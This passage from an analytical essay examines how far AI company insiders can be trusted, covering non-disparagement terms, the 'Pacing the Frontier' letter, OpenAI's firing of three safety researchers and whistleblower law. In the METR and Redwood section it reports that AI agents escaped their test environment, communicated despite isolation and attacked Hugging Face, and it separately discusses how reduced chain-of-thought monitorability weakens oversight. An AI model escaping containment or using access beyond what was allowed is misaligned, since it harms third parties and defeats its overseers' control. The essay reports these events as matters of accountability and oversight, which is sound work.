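An insider does not have to be a good judge of all four claims, because the case for racing fails if any one of them is false. A legislator who gives each claim an 80% chance and treats them as independent should give the whole argument about a 41% chance (0.8 to the fourth power). If a former safety researcher convinces her that the developer has only a 40% chance of being careful enough, the figure falls to about 20%, even though the researcher has told her nothing about rivals.

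Different people can see the facts behind each claim:

| Claim | Who can see the facts best | Who else has useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals are close | Rivals' own staff | Governments with intelligence services, and anyone who tests released models |
| Rivals are less careful | Rivals' safety staff, and people who have worked at more than one developer | Outside evaluators whom several developers let in |
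| This developer is careful enough | Its safety staff and executives | Its board, and outside evaluators who can read its records |
| Slowing down would not help | Nobody, since it depends on how other companies and countries would respond | Governments, which could negotiate, and executives, who know whether they would slow down too |

Executives know a lot about most of these matters, but it is their argument that needs checking.

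### What former OpenAI staff said

Jan Leike, who had co-led the team on controlling superintelligent AI, complained on X when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had taken second place to new products. His testimony is especially useful because he had firsthand experience of leading a team that competed with products for attention and computing power.

Daniel Kokotajlo made the broader charge that OpenAI and others "have bought into the 'move fast and break things' approach" (Barrabi, 2024, *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT*). He knew OpenAI from working in its governance division, but he probably knew little more about the "others" than a well-connected outsider would.

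Todor Markov went further and questioned whether OpenAI had ever meant its promises. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, quoted his court declaration that the Charter "had been used as a smoke screen" to attract idealistic recruits while doing nothing real to restrain the company. If he is right, OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival was worth very little. But Markov inferred OpenAI's motives from Altman's denials about the exit terms and from the restructuring plan, both of which outsiders could also examine. Having worked at the company adds some weight to his conclusion, but less than it adds to Leike's complaint.

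The brief that Markov and eleven other former employees tried to file in 2025 also addressed the promise to step aside. They argued that shareholders in control of the business would want it to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety to do so", according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. An outside corporate lawyer could have made this argument from the published plan, but the former employees could add that some of them had turned down offers from Google or Anthropic because they believed in the nonprofit's oversight. OpenAI ultimately left its nonprofit in control, so their prediction remains untested.

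### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Neither company is acting responsibly."

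According to Stanciuc, Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it a sham. He thought researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not decide alone to build such systems.

Coxon's posts, which the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ translated in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, compared how staff at OpenAI and Anthropic thought about the race. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. Coxon thought that anyone who accepted such a race needed extraordinary confidence that no better course existed. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who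 warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he wanted AI companies to coordinate and said that even a temporary pause on improving models might be necessary.

Coxon gave up equity that he had not yet earned when he left Anthropic, whereas people leaving OpenAI in 2024 risked losing equity that had already vested. Anthropic's staff had to stay six months before any stock vested, and he left after four, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. He lost the equity under ordinary terms, and nobody had asked him to keep quiet in return for it. His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, though a sincere person can be wrong. He still held equity in OpenAI, which might have given him a reason to attack only Anthropic, but he criticised both companies.

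Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about the future, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". On the narrow question of what Anthropic had done so far, the account of its most prominent critic favoured the company. Critics rarely volunteer facts like this, and his doing so makes the rest of his account easier to believe. It also means his case against Anthropic rested mainly on a forecast and on his opinion about who should decide.

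Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct about the danger. Stanciuc quoted him as saying there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He has stayed at the company nevertheless. The two men agree on the danger and the lack of a plan. They seem to disagree mostly about whether a worried person does more good inside a company in the AI race or outside it, and more inside information would probably not settle that.

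### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warned that AI progress might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that competitive pressure kept every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

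A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, including 330 people who worked at OpenAI, 533 at Anthropic, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. By the next day Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did Leike, Markov and Coxon. So did Joshua Achiam, who had objected to the open letter of June 2024 for giving staff too much freedom to disclose secrets.

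The signatories supported part of the race reasoning, agreeing with OpenAI's leaders that no company could usefully stop by itself. But they cast doubt on the rest by asking for tools to help companies and countries slow down together, which they evidently hoped might be possible. They did not call for a pause, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that they did not agree with one another.

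The 2026 letter is much weaker evidence of dissent than the 2024 letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman's remark that OpenAI had helped shape its language. A former employee could probably have signed it even under OpenAI's old exit terms, since it criticises no company. Seven people signed the 2024 letter by name, which asked companies to give something up, while 867 signed the 2026 letter by name alongside their bosses. Another 267 signed the 2026 letter anonymously. Some may have wanted privacy, but others may have worried about seeming disloyal despite their leaders' approval.

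Seventy signatories added comments, and a few defended at least part of the race. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wrote that the United States should keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the pace was dangerous yet, although he had seen competition pressure companies to cut corners on safety. But Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that people had to coordinate to slow it down in order to survive. Swante Scholz of Google was one of the few to criticise his own employer, writing that he worried it was contributing to the race.

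### Why insiders can mislead

People who speak out are not a random sample of the staff. Suppose that ten of a company's 500 former employees call it reckless. The public would hear from ten critics whether 100 of the 500 (20%) thought so and one in ten spoke out, or only 20 (4%) thought so and half spoke out.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what most insiders think, but it matters less when an insider reports a fact. If a former tester says her managers cancelled half the tests on a model, her colleagues' silence has little bearing on whether they did, and a journalist can check the claim by looking for documents or asking the managers.

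Some critics have also joined competitors. Leike and Markov work for Anthropic, which gains if customers and recruits come to see OpenAI as careless. However, Markov told Goldman that a large part of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk's lawsuit succeeded. His financial interest conflicted with his employer's, so we can infer little about his motives from his current job alone.

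Colleagues with similar access disagree, as the comments on the 2026 letter show, so a legislator who hears Gao and Moore cannot simply defer to "the insiders" on whether to slow down. But she can learn from where they agree. Both accepted that any slowdown would have to involve other countries or companies. Hadfield, who was less alarmed than Gao, still reported pressure to cut corners. A claim is more likely to be true if people on opposite sides report it than if only the critics do.

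Insiders' forecasts deserve less trust than their reports of what has already happened. Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade and is now at Google, wrote beside her signature that the speed of progress had repeatedly surprised her, even as she kept revising her predictions. Matthew Rahtz, also of Google, called the recent pace a shock after three years of evaluating what AI systems can do. Both had underestimated the speed of progress, but that gives no reason to think that insiders will predict a catastrophe, or its absence, any better.

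### What OpenAI's directors were not told

On paper a board of directors is better placed than any employee to judge whether a company is careful. It can demand documents, question every department and dismiss the chief executive. Helen Toner, who was on the OpenAI board that fired Altman in November 2023, explained in a podcast the following May why this had not been enough. Meyer (2024), in *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud*, summarised three of her allegations:

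- OpenAI announced ChatGPT in 2022 without warning its board.
- Altman did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while claiming to have no financial interest in the company.
- On several occasions he gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" for the directors to know how well those processes worked.

The last allegation matters most for the race reasoning. If Toner is right, the board, which had the strongest formal power to judge whether OpenAI was careful enough, was relying on the account of the chief executive it was supposed to judge. The staff who ran the safety processes could have corrected him only if they were willing to contradict him to the board.

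OpenAI replied that it was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues. It pointed to an independent review, which had concluded that concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development were not the basis for the board's decision. That finding does not show that the board was well informed about safety, because directors who could not find out how well the safety processes worked would have had little evidence on which to fire anyone for unsafe work. Toner had her own reputation to defend after the failed dismissal, so her account needs support from others, and OpenAI's staff were best able to supply it.

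### What METR and Redwood could see from inside

OpenAI has since shown that outside evaluators can learn a great deal if a company gives them access. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page account and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

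METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned on two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. From these they worked out that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

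No single employee could easily have established this by reading. There was so much material that the investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted were often unreliable. On this kind of question, evaluators with access to the records can do better than a former employee relying on memory, even a good one.

However, OpenAI set most of the limits on the investigators' access. It defined the dates they could examine and could redact any non-public information from their text. They wrote that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing further that was important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, complained that the investigators had not had access to the model responsible for 95% of the activity. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause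 investigations* reported that METR later called for much deeper access in such cases, including the ability to run every model involved, interview staff and search training data.

METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models for the analysis. Its hope of being invited back was probably a more important influence than the credits. In a footnote, the investigators acknowledged that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. An evaluator who needs another invitation is somewhat like a former employee who needs a place in the next tender offer, although METR could at least tell its readers about the pressure.

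The investigators also studied the agents, not the managers. Their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its plans for fixing the problem and earlier incidents during training. Yet the company had seen warning signs weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). To decide whether OpenAI was careful enough, the public would need to know who noticed those signs, whom they told and why nobody stopped the tests. OpenAI's staff can answer those questions from experience, but outsiders would have to read their messages or interview them.

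Even the investigation that OpenAI allowed depended on insiders. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, said he had been the company's main technical contact for METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). An evaluator who spends a few days at a company needs someone like him to explain what the records are, which ones are missing and what an odd result means.

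Regulators have similar difficulties. European law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* noted that the duty applies only once a model is on the market. The model OpenAI called the main driver of the attack was an internal research model it had never released. Without disclosure by the company or an employee, a regulator might not have known which model to ask about.

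### Where insiders are irreplaceable

Insiders are one of several sources of evidence on whether rivals are close. Outsiders can compare released models, and governments can use intelligence services to examine foreign laboratories. American researchers learn little about China from their jobs. Alex Zhao of OpenAI wrote in his comment on the 2026 letter that an arms race with China was a much larger threat than competition between American companies, while Michael Thiessen of Google wrote that China had shown a desire to collaborate on safety. A diplomat would probably be a better judge of China's intentions than either of them.

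Insiders can still report what their leaders privately believed about rivals. Coxon touched on this when he told Mills that the mood sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help to justify pushing ahead. This was one person's impression based on four months at the company, but no outsider could have reported it.

People who have worked at two developers are the most useful witnesses on whether rivals are less careful. Coxon, Leike and Markov all have, which partly answers the objection that insiders see only one company. Critics should therefore not lose all credibility by joining a competitor, since that is how they come to know both companies. But if both companies demand a non-disparagement promise, a researcher who has worked at both cannot safely say which was more careless. Evaluators who ran the same tests inside several companies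 could eventually make a fairer comparison.

Insiders are hardest to replace when the question is whether this developer is careful enough, at least as sources on what the company did. Directors can learn this only if somebody tells them the truth, and METR's investigators could not cover all of it in six days. With full access to records and staff, evaluators could do much of this work, and might do it more reliably. But insiders have no special authority on how much care is enough. Hubinger can tell the public that he puts the risk above 10%, but the people who would bear that risk are entitled to their own opinion on whether anyone should take it.

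Insiders are least needed for judging whether slowing down would help. In September 2026 the lead sponsors of three state laws on AI safety wrote, in a letter hosted by the New York State Assembly (2026), that coordinated efforts to pace development were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe. They called on the leading companies to work together, and they did not need an employee's access to form that view. An insider could still tell them whether her company's leaders had ever asked a rival to slow down with them, and how the rival responded.

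## Did the reversal restore accountability?

OpenAI's reversal in May 2024 gave most former employees back the freedom to criticise the company. It did much less for people who still worked there, and OpenAI kept control of several things that had made former staff cautious, above all whether they could sell their equity. How safely an insider can contradict OpenAI now depends largely on what the company has done since then and on laws passed after the reversal.

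### What OpenAI gave up and what it kept

Bloomberg reported on 23 May 2024 that OpenAI had made three concessions. The company told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the release. It said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers. It also released former employees from existing non-disparagement obligations, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". According to CNBC, OpenAI added that it would not enforce non-solicitation terms, which typically stop departing employees from recruiting their former colleagues.

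OpenAI's promise not to cancel vested units was its most valuable concession, because the threat of losing them had made refusing to sign so expensive. But OpenAI made the promise in a message, which did not by itself change the contract. Clause 7.5(c) of the holding-company agreement still provided that units lapsed without a signed release. A former employee who relied on the message and spoke out could probably have held OpenAI to it, though she might have had to persuade an arbitrator.

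OpenAI changed only its standard exit papers, so it could still negotiate a non-disparagement agreement when it settled a dispute or paid an executive to leave. On the employees' view, there is little wrong with that if the person is free to refuse, but on the public-duty view, whether it is acceptable depends on what the executive knows.

OpenAI had a fair reason to treat mutual agreements differently, since releasing only the employee would have left the company bound. But it could have offered to cancel both promises and let each former employee choose. The exception may also have mattered more than its wording suggests. A junior researcher with seven days to sign a standard form could hardly have made OpenAI promise anything in return, so the people with mutual agreements were probably senior managers or people who had left after a dispute. Some of them would have known a great deal about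 how the company's leaders made decisions.

People who had signed the release also still had to honor the rest of it, including the waiver of their legal claims and the secrecy required by clause 12, which covered staffing. A former employee could now call OpenAI reckless, but she might still have breached that clause by disclosing how many people the company had moved off safety work.

### Selling rights, senators and a policy on raising concerns

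In May, OpenAI said nothing about who could take part in future tender offers. In June, after CNBC reported on the old rules, OpenAI gave former staff the same sales limit as current staff, which removed an obvious penalty for leaving. But the change was a company policy, and OpenAI kept its power under clause 7.9(a) to decide who could sell.

The October 2025 conversion turned units into ordinary shares, so contract terms about cancelling or buying back units mostly no longer applied. How much safer this made former staff depends on the terms of the new shares. Shareholders in a private company usually still need its cooperation to sell, so a former employee like Ho, whose vested equity was still locked up in July 2026, has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI even if nobody there has threatened him. A stock market listing would remove most of that reason once any initial ban on selling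 expired.

On 22 July 2024 five senators led by Brian Schatz asked OpenAI to go further, giving it a deadline of 13 August. According to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024), they wanted the company to commit to not enforcing non-disparagement agreements and to removing "any other provisions" that it could use to penalise employees who raised concerns. That request would have covered mutual agreements, and probably the company's power to exclude people from share sales.

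Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told The Washington Post that the company had removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. On 1 August Altman wrote on X that in May OpenAI had voided those terms, along with the provisions that let it cancel vested equity. His summary was broader than the May concession, which kept mutual non-disparagement agreements in force.

Stephen Kohn, the lawyer who represented the whistleblowers in the SEC complaint, called the senators' requests "not sufficient" and asked what steps OpenAI was taking to "cure that cultural message". Kohn was arguing for his clients, but he had a point. Someone who has learned from her employer's agreements that criticism is dangerous may stay quiet for years after the employer withdraws them. Few of the people who received the release email said anything in public.

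OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in January 2026, addressed the SEC complaint's allegation that staff needed the company's consent before reporting. The policy allowed reports to authorities and forbade leaks to the media, but it did not make clear whether staff could take concerns to outside safety organisations such as METR, which they were supposed to work with. OpenAI and three of its safety researchers fell out over this question in autumn 2026.

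### How critics have fared

Former employees have criticised OpenAI in court papers and newspapers since 2024. Current employees and outside critics have had mixed experiences.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive a few weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, report that OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies. They argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such cases, and that the remaining staff notice this. But a company would find it equally hard to prove that its reason was honest, so one such case is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats dissent.

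OpenAI also has critics who never worked there. In 2025, while fighting Musk's lawsuit, it served subpoenas (legal demands for documents) on several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind them. Nathan Calvin of Encode said OpenAI had also asked for his private messages about SB 53, California's AI safety bill, which had no obvious connection with Musk's money. A company sued by a competitor can reasonably ask who funds a campaign against it. But a small group has to pay lawyers to respond, so a subpoena can discourage other critics even if it turns up nothing.

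In one case, current employees objected to OpenAI's links with a political group and largely got what they wanted. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had pledged $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections). According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, staff pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, about the links at a tense meeting in May 2026. On 1 June OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the group, and at least two researchers welcomed the post under their own names.

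Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, reported on the continuing dispute for Semafor from internal Slack messages. According to a summary of that report in the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm, *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026), staff warned that the donations were damaging OpenAI's reputation and might drive colleagues to rivals such as Anthropic. Brockman then dropped the second $25 million. He called the committee a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026).

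This is good evidence that OpenAI's staff can object to a leader's conduct and change it. But Brockman's donations were public, so nobody had to reveal a secret to criticise them. The staff also had bargaining power that former employees lack, because OpenAI feared losing them to a competitor. A researcher who thinks the company is building an unsafe model has the same bargaining power, but she would have a much harder time making her case without discussing confidential work.

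### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on that incident. Wang had helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had also signed "Pacing the Frontier" and, according to the three, coined the term "pacing".

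All three wanted AI companies to keep their models monitorable. Current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people can read it to check whether a model is planning something harmful. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, passes information through some of its layers more than once before it writes anything down. This seems to make the model more capable and its reasoning harder to follow. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with its earlier models.

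Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said publicly that he shared the worry but that Astra had not gone far in this direction. So the company's leaders and the researchers agreed on the danger, at least in principle. Competition also makes the danger worse, because a developer that gives up a useful technique to keep its models readable will fall behind any rival that keeps using it.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what happened next. On 1 September the news site The Information published a story about Astra's new technique, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. They saw that some of the three had set messages to disappear in their chats with an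 outside safety researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

Balesni said the investigators identified this person as Ryan Greenblatt, who was chief scientist of Redwood Research that summer and had worked on the METR investigation. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

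The three say that OpenAI gave them different reasons and put nothing in writing:

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply | What OpenAI has since said on that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job | Staff did not have approval to use Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean that he had leaked secrets | He had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed secrets from what he shared | The same |
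| Wang | She had opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she reported the mistake within minutes | It had no problem with the access itself |

OpenAI has given its reasons for firing the three safety researchers only in general terms. On 1 October it told CBS News that they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). On 9 October its research leaders wrote in a longer statement that the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", and that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns (reproduced in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

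OpenAI also told NPR that each of the three had violated its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The company did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident, according to Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. OpenAI's account is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard in his exit meeting, unless the person who dismissed him gave only part of the reason.

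The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, on 8 October, addressing it to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. They denied being the source for The Information and pointed out that its story had undermined their attempt to get companies to agree limits on models that nobody can monitor. They wrote that OpenAI's rules for working with outside investigators were still "being developed in real time" and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood.

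They asked OpenAI to keep its most advanced models monitorable and to honor its promise to embed outside safety auditors. They also asked it to support open discussion between its researchers and outside experts, with clear rules on how staff may work with those experts. OpenAI replied that it "strongly" agreed. Wang answered, "Let's see how that pans out."

### Which account the evidence supports

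Several facts favour OpenAI. If it was looking for the source of a leaked design, it had reason to be suspicious when it found disappearing messages between its staff and the person it suspected. The three had also criticised the company or its industry in public for some time without losing their jobs. Balesni had written, while working there, that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. In a post that thezvi reproduced, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. By the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", and nobody suggests that the company tried to remove them all.

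Other facts favour the researchers. OpenAI has changed or qualified at least two of the three reasons the researchers say it gave them, and it has not said publicly what the further breach was. Korbak and Balesni had unusually important roles in two efforts that were awkward for the company, the METR investigation and the attempt to limit opaque designs. Balesni said publicly that the three were fired for putting safety above OpenAI's near-term corporate interests, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Both the researchers and OpenAI had an obvious interest in being believed.

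A company may have good reasons to say little, since a detailed explanation might expose it to a lawsuit, harm the people it has dismissed or reveal part of the secret it was trying to protect. These reasons explain OpenAI's public silence better than its silence towards the researchers. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to them directly with any specific concerns, and telling a researcher privately what she did wrong reveals nothing she doesn't already know. OpenAI may have expected the researchers to publish anything it sent. thezvi pointed out that OpenAI had told Aschenbrenner plainly why it was dismissing him in 2024, and that this had made the company look worse.

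Both accounts may be sincere if nobody at OpenAI had written down how staff should talk to outside investigators during an emergency. OpenAI's leaders may believe that the researchers broke its rules, while the researchers believe that they followed them. Balesni has allowed for something like this. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes his wish that it had been "just a badly executed investigation", made worse by paranoia and lack of sleep. On the evidence published so far, nobody outside OpenAI can rule out a serious breach, a pretext or a muddle.

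### What the dismissals mean for people who stayed

In a post quoted by The Indian Express, Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". Korbak told the Journal that his former colleagues were now afraid to do either. His evidence is second-hand and he is not neutral, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI's account is true. As Understanding AI observed, a company that had retaliated against its staff would have strong reasons to deny it, so OpenAI's denial cannot reassure employees much.

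In one respect these employees are worse off than people who left in 2024. OpenAI's old exit papers were harsh, but people who signed them knew what they were forbidden to do. An employee who knows only that three colleagues handled information wrongly, but not how, has to guess what is forbidden. If she is cautious, she may stop having conversations that OpenAI would have allowed.

The three researchers, on the other hand, told their side within about a week. They criticised OpenAI by name, on X and in the press, and did not say that this put their vested equity at risk. Under the old terms, each would have had to weigh that risk before posting. The 2024 reversal therefore did some good here, although the public heard from them at this length only after they had lost their jobs.

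Their dismissal may also weaken the outside checks that OpenAI has promised. Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would give independent evaluators continuing access, and in October the company announced a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood had assessed its safety systems from inside. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", in which case evaluators could miss problems even if they read every document they received.

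In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access like an employee's, and said its own employees should share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures. That exception supports OpenAI's claim that model architectures are unusually sensitive, since a rival with a strong interest in looking open protects them too. But Anthropic's employees can read the rule before they speak, which is much of what the three researchers had asked OpenAI for.

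### Whether California's new law would have helped

The signatories of the June 2024 letter wrote that the law protected reports of illegal acts, but that many AI risks were legal. California lawmakers responded to this gap with SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious danger, and from using contracts to stop them reporting it.

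However, according to Sayidali and colleagues, the act protects warnings about safety only if the risk is "catastrophic", meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The main protection also covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing such risks, so a product engineer who happened to see a test cancelled might not qualify.

In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that California law protects whistleblowers who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside AI safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

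Bullock was writing before the researchers had given their accounts, and he withheld judgement on the dismissals. His analysis suggests that their legal protection may depend on why OpenAI dismissed them, which is disputed. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak for the way he talked to METR, he probably has no protection as a whistleblower, however honest his motives. If, as he believes, it dismissed him for telling his managers that its models were becoming impossible to monitor, he may be protected, because that was an internal report by someone who worked on safety. Korbak would still have to show reasonable grounds for thinking the danger reached the catastrophic threshold.

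If SB 53 had been in force in spring 2024, it would have prohibited little in OpenAI's exit paperwork. Clause 5 of the General Release already let former employees give information to government agencies. The harm came mainly from clause 14, which restricted what they could tell everyone else, and SB 53 has no rule against that. SB 53 also does not stop companies from making vested equity depend on a promise not to criticise them, although California's older wage laws might prohibit this.

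### The federal bill and the European rules

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025, would give wider protection by covering employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not anyone has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues note that this standard has protected federal employees for decades, and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. They say it is unclear whether a private employee who had warned the government before the Hugging Face attack would have had any protection.

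Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says the bill covers former as well as current employees. It would also treat a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger as a violation that staff could report. Under the bill, a researcher who had left OpenAI and thought it had ignored a dangerous test result could have gone to the government without first finding a statute that the company had broken. The bill offers no reward like the SEC's.

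The bill would also bar agreements, made before any dispute arises, that force employees into private arbitration. Under such a rule in 2024, a retaliation claim could have gone to open court instead of the arbitration that clause 20 required, and everyone who had signed the same form could have read the judgment.

Congress has not passed the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But the Senate's 50–46 vote on 14 July was not enough to begin debate on the defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported that Democrats had objected to its funding level and to military action involving Iran, neither of which concerned whistleblowers. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous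 consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would replace state safety laws for the most advanced models with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By November, Representative Lori Trahan, who had written to Altman about the exit terms in 2024, was reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Whether employees in California would keep SB 53's protections depends on the final wording.

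European Union law is more generous to whistleblowers in one way. Since 2 August 2026 its whistleblower rules have covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. They can protect a person who goes to the press, under conditions OpenAI summarised in its own policy, and an employer cannot remove this protection by contract. A former employee in Europe who revealed a breach after a regulator ignored her report could therefore have broken a promise like clause 14 without penalty.

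But these rules protect reports of breaches, and much of what worries insiders is lawful. They also do little for most of OpenAI's researchers, who work in the United States under American contracts. The three sets of rules compare as follows:

| Rules | Status in late 2026 | What an insider may report | Effect on the 2024 exit terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January | Catastrophic danger, inside the company or to the authorities | Little, since the release already allowed reports to agencies |
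| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending | A substantial and specific danger, even if legal | Clearer protection for reports and no forced arbitration, but no general right to criticise |
| EU whistleblower rules | Cover the AI Act since August | Breaches of the law, and sometimes to the press | Could override the promise of silence for a breach, mainly for staff in Europe |

None of these measures would have protected the simplest speech that clause 14 threatened, such as a former employee saying in an interview that she thought OpenAI's case for racing was wrong. She would not have been reporting a danger to an authority or a breach of the law. The June 2024 letter's first request was a ban on non-disparagement agreements, but legislators have mostly taken up its later requests, on reporting channels.

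There is a reasonable case for leaving the law as it is. A law that protected all criticism of employers would disrupt ordinary severance deals in every industry, and bad publicity was enough to make OpenAI and Anthropic change their terms. But publicity worked because somebody leaked the papers and OpenAI was famous. A smaller AI developer could still write OpenAI's old clause into its contracts, and outsiders might not notice for years.

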